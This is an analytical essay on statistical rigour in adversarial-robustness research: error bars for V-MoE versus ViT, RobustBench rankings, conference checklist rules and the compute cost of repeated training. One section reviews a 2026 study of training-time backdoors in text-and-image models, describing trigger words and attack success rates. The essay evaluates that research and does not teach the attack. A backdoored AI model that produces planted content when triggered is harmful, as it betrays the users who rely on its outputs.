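A straight line fits the ImageNet errors well, with a drop of 0.31 points for each doubling of the experts. The scatter around the line gives a rough estimate of the training noise:

√( Σ (error − line)² / (5 − 2) ) = 0.21 points

This estimate is especially valuable because it includes random variation from pre-training. Some of the scatter may come from real curvature in the trend, in which case the noise is even smaller. The charitable reading therefore has some support. But the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only five models, and the upper 95% limit on the noise is about 0.6 points.

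The estimate also applies only to unaltered images. The paper gives no scores for attacked ImageNet images for the four models with more than two experts, whose curves roughly coincide. If those curves lay within one point of each other at some attack budget, that would suggest a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, with an upper limit of about 1.4. Publishing the values behind the curves would let readers make this calculation properly and would require no further training.

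The team attributed any difference between the 16-expert and 32-expert curves on JFT to noise, which it had not measured. The two models' false discovery rates on unaltered images differ by only 0.1 points, but two runs are far too few to establish that the noise is tiny. Even if the standard deviation were 1.1 points, two runs would differ by 0.1 points or less about 5% of the time.

### How much noise would erase the lead?

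Without a measured standard deviation, a reader can still work out how large it would have to be to undermine a result. If a team trains each of two models once, and scores from both methods have a standard deviation of σ between runs, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2 · σ. The gap is significant at the 95% level only if it exceeds 1.96 times that, so

σ < gap / (1.96 · √2) = gap / 2.77

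On unaltered ImageNet images, V-MoE-B/32 leads ViT-B/32 by 1.5 points after ordinary fine-tuning and by 1.9 points after adversarial fine-tuning. The first lead is statistically significant if σ is below 0.54 points, and the second if σ is below 0.69. If the team used all 50,000 validation images, sampling error from the test images lowers these limits only slightly, to about 0.51 and 0.65.

The first gap appears to pass, based on measurements by Allingham and colleagues. Over eight seeds, ViT-B/32 had an average error of 18.65% and V-MoE-B/32 had 16.76%. The standard deviations were about 0.23 and 0.14 points, and their upper limits, 0.41 and 0.25, are both below 0.54. The average gap of 1.9 points is about 20 standard errors.

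Their V-MoE has experts only near the end of the network, and their fine-tuning used smaller batches and a wider search for good settings. These changes probably explain why ViT scored 0.7 points higher than in the robustness paper and V-MoE 1.0 points higher. These differences are several times the standard deviation between seeds, so the training recipe affects the results more than the seed here.

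The eight runs probably started from the same pre-trained models, since Allingham and colleagues describe fine-tuning from existing ones. If so, the differences between the runs don't include chance variation from pre-training. The estimate of 0.21 points from the five V-MoE models does include it and is about the same size. Neither measurement is conclusive, but together they make it unlikely that chance explains V-MoE's 1.5-point lead on unaltered images.

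The lead under attack is harder to judge, because it appears only in plots. A reader who estimates a gap from them can divide it by 2.77:

| Gap estimated from the plot | Largest standard deviation at which it survives |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.36 points |
| 3 points | 1.08 points |
| 5 points | 1.80 points |
| 10 points | 3.61 points |

For the adversarially fine-tuned pair, the closest measurements come from adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On the full test set, Wu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.20 points, and Gowal and colleagues found 0.39. If V-MoE and ViT vary about as much, a gap of a little over one point would be enough to distinguish the two models. The gap would need to be about two points if they vary by the 0.74 points that Patil and colleagues found on 1,000 images.

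For the pair with ordinary fine-tuning, the measurements give almost no guidance. Le and Cao's small MNIST networks, which also had no adversarial training, had a standard deviation of 28.9 points in certified robustness. With that much variation, even a 79-point gap between two single runs could be due to chance. Networks that small are a poor guide to V-MoE, but they show why a stable error rate on unaltered images doesn't establish stability under attack.

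Allingham and colleagues also tested their models on ImageNet-C, a set of images corrupted by noise, blur and other distortions. V-MoE-B/32's error rate was 3.6 points lower than ViT-B/32's, and both models' standard deviations were 0.25 points or less. V-MoE's advantage on these images is therefore repeatable, at least across fine-tuning runs. This makes an advantage under attack more plausible, although the corruptions aren't chosen to hurt the model most, as adversarial changes are.

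### Which of the paper's conclusions still stand

The theorem doesn't depend on any training run, so noise can't affect it. V-MoE's lower error on unaltered images very probably reflects the architecture. The curves are good evidence that this particular V-MoE resisted the team's attacks better than this particular ViT, because the test set is large and both attacks gave the same result. But the paper's claim is about mixture-of-experts models in general, and the team has only one pre-trained model of each kind and no measure of how much the results would change with another.

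The claim that more experts help on JFT rests on a trend over several separately trained models, which is stronger evidence than a comparison of two models. On unaltered images, the false discovery rate falls by 0.82 points each time the number of experts doubles, about six standard errors. The scatter around that line is 0.45 points, so two models must differ by about 1.25 points to be distinguishable. Only the step from four experts to eight is that large. The overall improvement is convincing, but the data can't show whether it really stops at 16 experts. The trend probably has the same direction under attack, but readers can't test this without the scores.

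The paper claims that V-MoE roughly matches the larger ViT-B++/32, but it doesn't state how large a difference would still count as a match. On unaltered ImageNet images, ViT-B++/32 has 0.6 points less error. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points per model, the 90% interval for that difference runs from 0.1 to 1.1 points. The two models are therefore equivalent only if a difference of 1.1 points doesn't matter, yet the paper treats the 1.5-point lead over ViT-B/32 as meaningful.

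### "Very similar results" in RobustBench

Croce and colleagues make the narrower and better supported claim that repeating AutoAttack on the same model with different seeds leads to "very similar results". They state what varied, how many times they repeated the attack and how much the scores differed.

A leaderboard's purpose is to rank models, so a metric's stability can be judged against the gaps between neighbouring models. Given the variation of 0.016 points measured for one of the 25 most robust CIFAR-10 models in the paper, a gap has to exceed 0.044 points to stand out from the attack's randomness. Of the 24 gaps between these models, 22 do. A new attack seed would therefore rarely change the order.

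If each method's scores had a standard deviation of 0.39 points between training runs with different seeds, as Gowal and colleagues measured for one network, a gap would have to exceed 1.08 points to be distinguishable from that variation. Only five of the 24 gaps do. With Wu and colleagues' standard deviation of 0.20 points, the threshold would be 0.55 points and six gaps would exceed it. The leaderboard reliably ranks finished models, but reading it as a ranking of training methods assumes stability across training runs, which Croce and colleagues neither tested nor claimed.

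### A thousand prompts and one training run

Similar reasoning still appears in recent work. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in models that generate both text and images. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted by an attacker during training, that a trigger such as a common word later sets off. They report that the attack succeeded in 55% of generations on one model and, with a different way of planting the backdoor, in an average of 63.1% on another.

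The paper's checklist answer on error bars is "No". The stated reasons are that each result comes from 1,000 prompts or image-text pairs, which "provide a stable empirical signal", and that repeating all the training would cost too much.

A thousand independent prompts make the score fairly precise for one trained model. The standard error at 55% is 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 58%. But the attack's success also depends on how well the model learned the backdoor during training, and testing a single model can't show how much that varies between training runs. If the standard deviation between runs were 5 points, the 95% interval for a new run would be about ±10 points, and using 10,000 prompts instead of 1,000 would barely narrow it.

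Braun and colleagues also point to consistent trends across model architectures and attack scenarios. These trends are better evidence of stability than the number of prompts because they involve separately trained models, as in the V-MoE series. They also cite a human evaluation, which can check how the outputs were graded but not how much results vary between training runs.

The evidence is strong enough to support the main claim that such backdoors are possible. If an untouched model almost never produces the planted content, a success rate of 55% would be significant even with a standard deviation of nearly 20 points between trainings. The exact rates are much less certain. For the 8.1-point gap between 55% and 63.1% to be significant, that standard deviation would have to be below about 2.5 points, even if each figure came from 1,000 independent prompts. These two figures therefore don't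 establish that one attack is more effective or one model more vulnerable than the other.

### Verdicts

| Claim | Evidence needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack is stable enough to omit error bars (Puigcerver and colleagues) | Scores under attack from several complete trainings of each model | Not shown |
| V-MoE-B/32 has lower error than ViT-B/32 on unaltered images | A standard deviation between trainings below 0.54 points | Very probably true |
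| Mixtures are more robust to attack than dense models | The gap under attack, and its variation over repeated pre-training | Plausible but not established |
| AutoAttack gives very similar results with different seeds (Croce and colleagues) | Repeated attacks on the same models | True for finished models |
| 1,000 prompts give a stable signal (Braun and colleagues) | Repeated training as well as many prompts | True for one trained model, not for the attack's usual success rate |

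## Why are error bars left out, and are the reasons good?

Researchers leave out error bars mostly because repeated training takes a lot of compute, because leaderboards rank single scores, or because they believe their scores are stable. The compute required is a good reason not to repeat a large pre-training run, but it doesn't justify leaving out error bars altogether. Researchers can estimate sampling error without further runs, and repeating an attack takes very little compute compared with training.

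### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS (2021) introduced its paper checklist because authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in discussing it. Authors answer each question with yes, no or n/a. In that year's instructions, NeurIPS (2021) made a written justification optional and gave computing cost as an example of an acceptable reason for omitting error bars. NeurIPS also told reviewers in its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2021) that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. NeurIPS (2022) kept the same three answers and the optional justification in the year of Google's mixture-of-experts paper.

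Under its 2026 rules, NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but still accepts a "no" answer if the authors justify it.

| Topic | What NeurIPS asks for in 2026 | What it accepts instead |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Some reasonable way for others to reproduce or verify the results | Limited access to a closed model, such as access for registered users |
| Data and code | Both, with the exact commands and software environment | "No", for example because the code is proprietary; reviewers can't reject a paper simply for missing code unless the code is central to its contribution |
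| Statistical significance | Error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the main claims | "No" with a justification, for example that repeated runs would cost too much |

The template that authors fill in contains a warning that reviewers will not look kindly on a "no" about reproducibility, but no such warning about error bars. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reprints a version of this template that shows how the error-bar question has changed. In 2022, the question's example was repeated runs with different random seeds. By 2024, it asked for error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or other appropriate information. Authors should now state which source of variation their error bars cover, but they can choose the source, and the instructions set no minimum number of runs. A team that trains one model and reports only its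 sampling error can therefore answer "yes".

The current reproducibility rule might have made little difference to the mixture-of-experts paper. Under the rule, a paper that contributes a new architecture only has to describe it fully, while one that contributes a new model should provide access to the model or a way to rebuild it, such as instructions for constructing the dataset. Outsiders have neither for the models pre-trained on JFT-300M. But the paper studied an existing architecture, so reviewers could reasonably disagree about which requirement applied.

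Other conferences have similar rules. ICML (2024) based its guidelines on the NeurIPS 2022 checklist and asks reviewers to treat them as one factor in their reviews. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, automatically rejects papers whose authors promised code or data and did not release it by the final deadline. It also classes empirical gains that lack baselines or statistical rigour as only "somewhat significant" on its review form. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, began publishing authors' checklists with their papers in 2025, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). NeurIPS also publishes them, which is how outsiders know why Google's team left out error bars.

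### How authors answer

Many authors think error bars don't apply to their results. Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre reported that 36% of submissions to NeurIPS 2019, which used an earlier checklist, described them as not applicable. None of the 11 papers on certified robustness that Le and Cao examined gave a confidence interval.

The evidence of change is better for code release. Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre found that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019, when the conference first used a checklist. NeurIPS also began to encourage code submission more strongly that year, so the checklist may not have caused the increase.

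Some authors give no reason. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 workshop paper, answers "No" on error bars in its checklist and leaves the justification blank. NeurIPS gives inconsistent instructions on whether this is acceptable, asking for a proper justification for a "no" but elsewhere calling written justifications optional. Computing time can't be the reason here, because calculating standard errors for the paper's formulas takes seconds.

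Researchers can answer "yes" without giving readers a usable error bar. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, developed an attack that alters the frequency patterns in an image. They repeated every experiment at least ten times with different seeds and answered "yes", but left error bars out of their figures to make the figures easier to read. They justified this by saying that the standard deviation was typically below "0.05 in absolute accuracy".

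A standard deviation of 0.05 means 5 percentage points if accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 1, which would matter in many comparisons. If accuracy is a percentage, the same figure would matter in almost none. The second reading is more plausible because the team attacked models that others had already trained, so the seeds probably changed only the attack. Stating the standard deviation and its unit in each caption would have made the scale clear without cluttering the figures.

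### What five runs would cost

The mixture-of-experts paper gives enough detail to estimate how much compute its missing error bars would require. The estimates in this table are based on the reported pre-training time on 32 TPUv3 cores. They assume that time grows with the number of forward and backward passes, and that image size is the same at every stage.

| What the team repeats | Passes in each direction, per model | Once, for both models | Five times |
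|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2.1 billion | 62 hours | 13 days |
| Adversarial fine-tuning with ten-step PGD | 451 million | 13 hours | 2.7 days |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41 million | 1.2 hours | 6 hours |
| 40-step PGD on 50,000 images at one budget | 2 million | 3.5 minutes | 18 minutes |

Each new pre-trained model also needs its own fine-tuning, so five complete adversarial runs would take nearly 16 days. The team had already trained each model once, so it needed only four more runs. Those four would have roughly doubled the paper's pre-training time, because pre-training its seven or more models had taken about 270 hours, estimated the same way.

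That is a substantial extra cost, but a manageable one for Google, whose team did not give cost as its reason. Few laboratories could afford five repeats of a project like AdvXL, which used thousands of GPU-days or TPU-days. Cost is also a bigger problem in robustness research than in most of machine learning. Chen and colleagues estimate that adversarial training generally takes ten times as much compute as ordinary training, close to the factor of eleven for ten-step PGD.

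### Cheaper designs

A team can save money by repeating only its most important comparison. For the mixture-of-experts paper, that would mean repeating V-MoE-B/32 and ViT-B/32, but not the larger dense model or the versions with fewer experts. This would satisfy the NeurIPS instructions, which call for error bars only on the main claims.

The team must then decide how to divide its budget between pre-training and fine-tuning. If one run of each costs c_pre and c_fine, the most precise average for a given budget comes from fine-tuning each pre-trained model F times, where

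F = (σ_fine / σ_pre) · √( c_pre / c_fine )

With the earlier illustrative standard deviations (0.8 points for pre-training and 0.3 for fine-tuning) and the costs in the table, F is 0.8 for adversarial fine-tuning and 2.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. The team should therefore run adversarial fine-tuning once per pre-trained model, or ordinary fine-tuning about three times, and spend the rest of the budget on more pre-training. If σ_pre were only 0.1 points, it would be best to run adversarial fine-tuning six or seven times per pre-trained model. Repeating only the fine-tuning is a good plan when results vary little between pre-training runs, but a team needs to repeat some pre-training to know whether they do.

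Smaller models can give a rough estimate of that luck. Guo and colleagues studied language models trained on noisy text. They pre-trained models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters, using three seeds for each setting. On one H200 GPU, a run took about 1 hour for the smaller model and 22 hours for the larger. They tested both on PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks. Combining their results for the three training methods used at both sizes gives a standard deviation between seeds of 0.57 points for the smaller model and 0.58 for the larger.

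In this case, the small model's variation would have predicted the large model's almost exactly, with about a twentieth of the compute per run. The close match is partly luck, because with this number of runs the true ratio of the standard deviations could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5. PIQA accuracy also doesn't measure adversarial robustness.

The same approach would have failed badly for Allingham and colleagues' V-MoE models. Using V-MoE-B/32 to estimate the variation of the much larger H/14 on ImageNet-A would have made the error bar about seven times too short. Measuring the variation at two or three sizes would help, because a clear trend would show that the smallest model is a poor guide to the largest.

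**Releasing several seeds** lets many researchers use the same set of pre-training runs. Google's MultiBERTs contains 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pre-trained with a different seed. PolyPythias adds nine seeds to Pythia, a public family of language models, at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Outsiders can fine-tune or attack every copy to see whether a result depends on one lucky pre-training run. Google could do this for V-MoE and ViT-B/32 without releasing any JFT images, but it has so far withheld even single copies of the paper's models.

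A team that can't afford any of these designs can still report the sampling error.

### Leaderboards rank single numbers

Convention is another reason for leaving out error bars. Chen and colleagues developed an addition to trained networks that sets small internal values to zero. They answered "NA" to the checklist question on error bars because RobustBench's tests are standardised and, in their view, already account for statistical variation.

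Standardised tests keep evaluation variance small, but the test set is finite and each entry is only one trained model. The table shows how much the finite test set matters for the top three entries that Chen and colleagues listed in 2024. Both test sets have 10,000 images, and the last column comes from McNemar's test at the 95% level.

| Entries compared | Robust accuracy | Lead | Lead is significant if the models disagree on fewer than |
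|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first and second | 71.07% and 70.69% | 38 images | 380 images |
| CIFAR-10, second and third | 70.69% and 69.71% | 98 images | 2,500 images |
| CIFAR-100, first and second | 42.67% and 41.80% | 87 images | 1,970 images |
| CIFAR-100, second and third | 41.80% and 39.18% | 262 images | Any number |

If two models disagree on 700 images, as in the earlier example, the top two CIFAR-10 entries are effectively tied, but the other three leads are significant. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reported 73.71% the same year, which is 264 images above the leader in this table. A lead that large is significant however often the models disagree.

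An error bar would probably have strengthened Chen and colleagues' claim. Their addition raised the second-placed CIFAR-10 model from 70.69% to 71.70%, a gain of 101 images. Random variation in training can't explain it, because the network's weights were the same before and after. Sampling error could explain it only if the addition changed the result on more than about 2,600 images. That is unlikely, because the addition was a small change to the network and moved accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.05 points.

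RobustBench could mark ties like the one between the top two CIFAR-10 entries without any new training. It already provides the weights of many models, so its maintainers could record which images each model classifies correctly under attack and, for any two models, count the images that only one classifies correctly.

### Would stricter rules help?

Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, objects to the statistical rules themselves. In *Standard error of what now* (2025), he describes statistics as "a bunch of arbitrary rules we use for approval" and asks who benefits if someone who has run code ten times also accounts properly for a normal approximation.

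He has a point about some of the NeurIPS instructions. Under them, authors should call an error bar "2-sigma" instead of a 96% confidence interval unless they have checked that the errors are normally distributed, but they don't have to report how many runs the bar comes from. With three runs, a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 4.30 instead of about 2, which matters far more than the name. But the instruction to state what varied is not arbitrary, because anyone reproducing a result needs to know whether its error bar covers attack seeds or whole training runs.

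Requiring five complete training runs would most hurt groups with little computing power. Five small CIFAR-10 models would take about 150 GPU hours at the average rate in Debenedetti and colleagues' study, which many university groups could manage. Almost none of them could do five large pre-training runs, so a strict rule would leave work on the largest models to the richest companies. A fairer rule would depend on the claim. A team claiming only that one particular model is robust could report sampling error, while a team claiming that its method produces more robust models would need to repeat training at a size it has the computing power for.

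Strict rules could also discourage companies from publishing. Without the mixture-of-experts paper, outsiders would not know that V-MoE kept its lead even when attacks changed much of its routing, a result that other groups can investigate with public data. This is a good argument against forcing companies to release their data, but a weak one against requiring error bars, because a standard deviation over five runs reveals nothing useful about the training images. Error bars matter even more when the data is closed, because outsiders can't measure the variation themselves.

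A strict rule could also encourage meaningless answers. If a "no" led to rejection, more authors might answer "n/a", or answer "yes" after running two seeds. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, and an honest "no" is more useful to readers than an error bar that covers the wrong source of variation.

AISTATS avoids much of this problem by letting reviewers mark a paper down for weak statistics without rejecting it. NeurIPS could also require a reason for every "no" and a sampling error for every main score, since neither takes any extra training. If the reason is that the results are stable, it could require authors to publish the measurements behind that claim.
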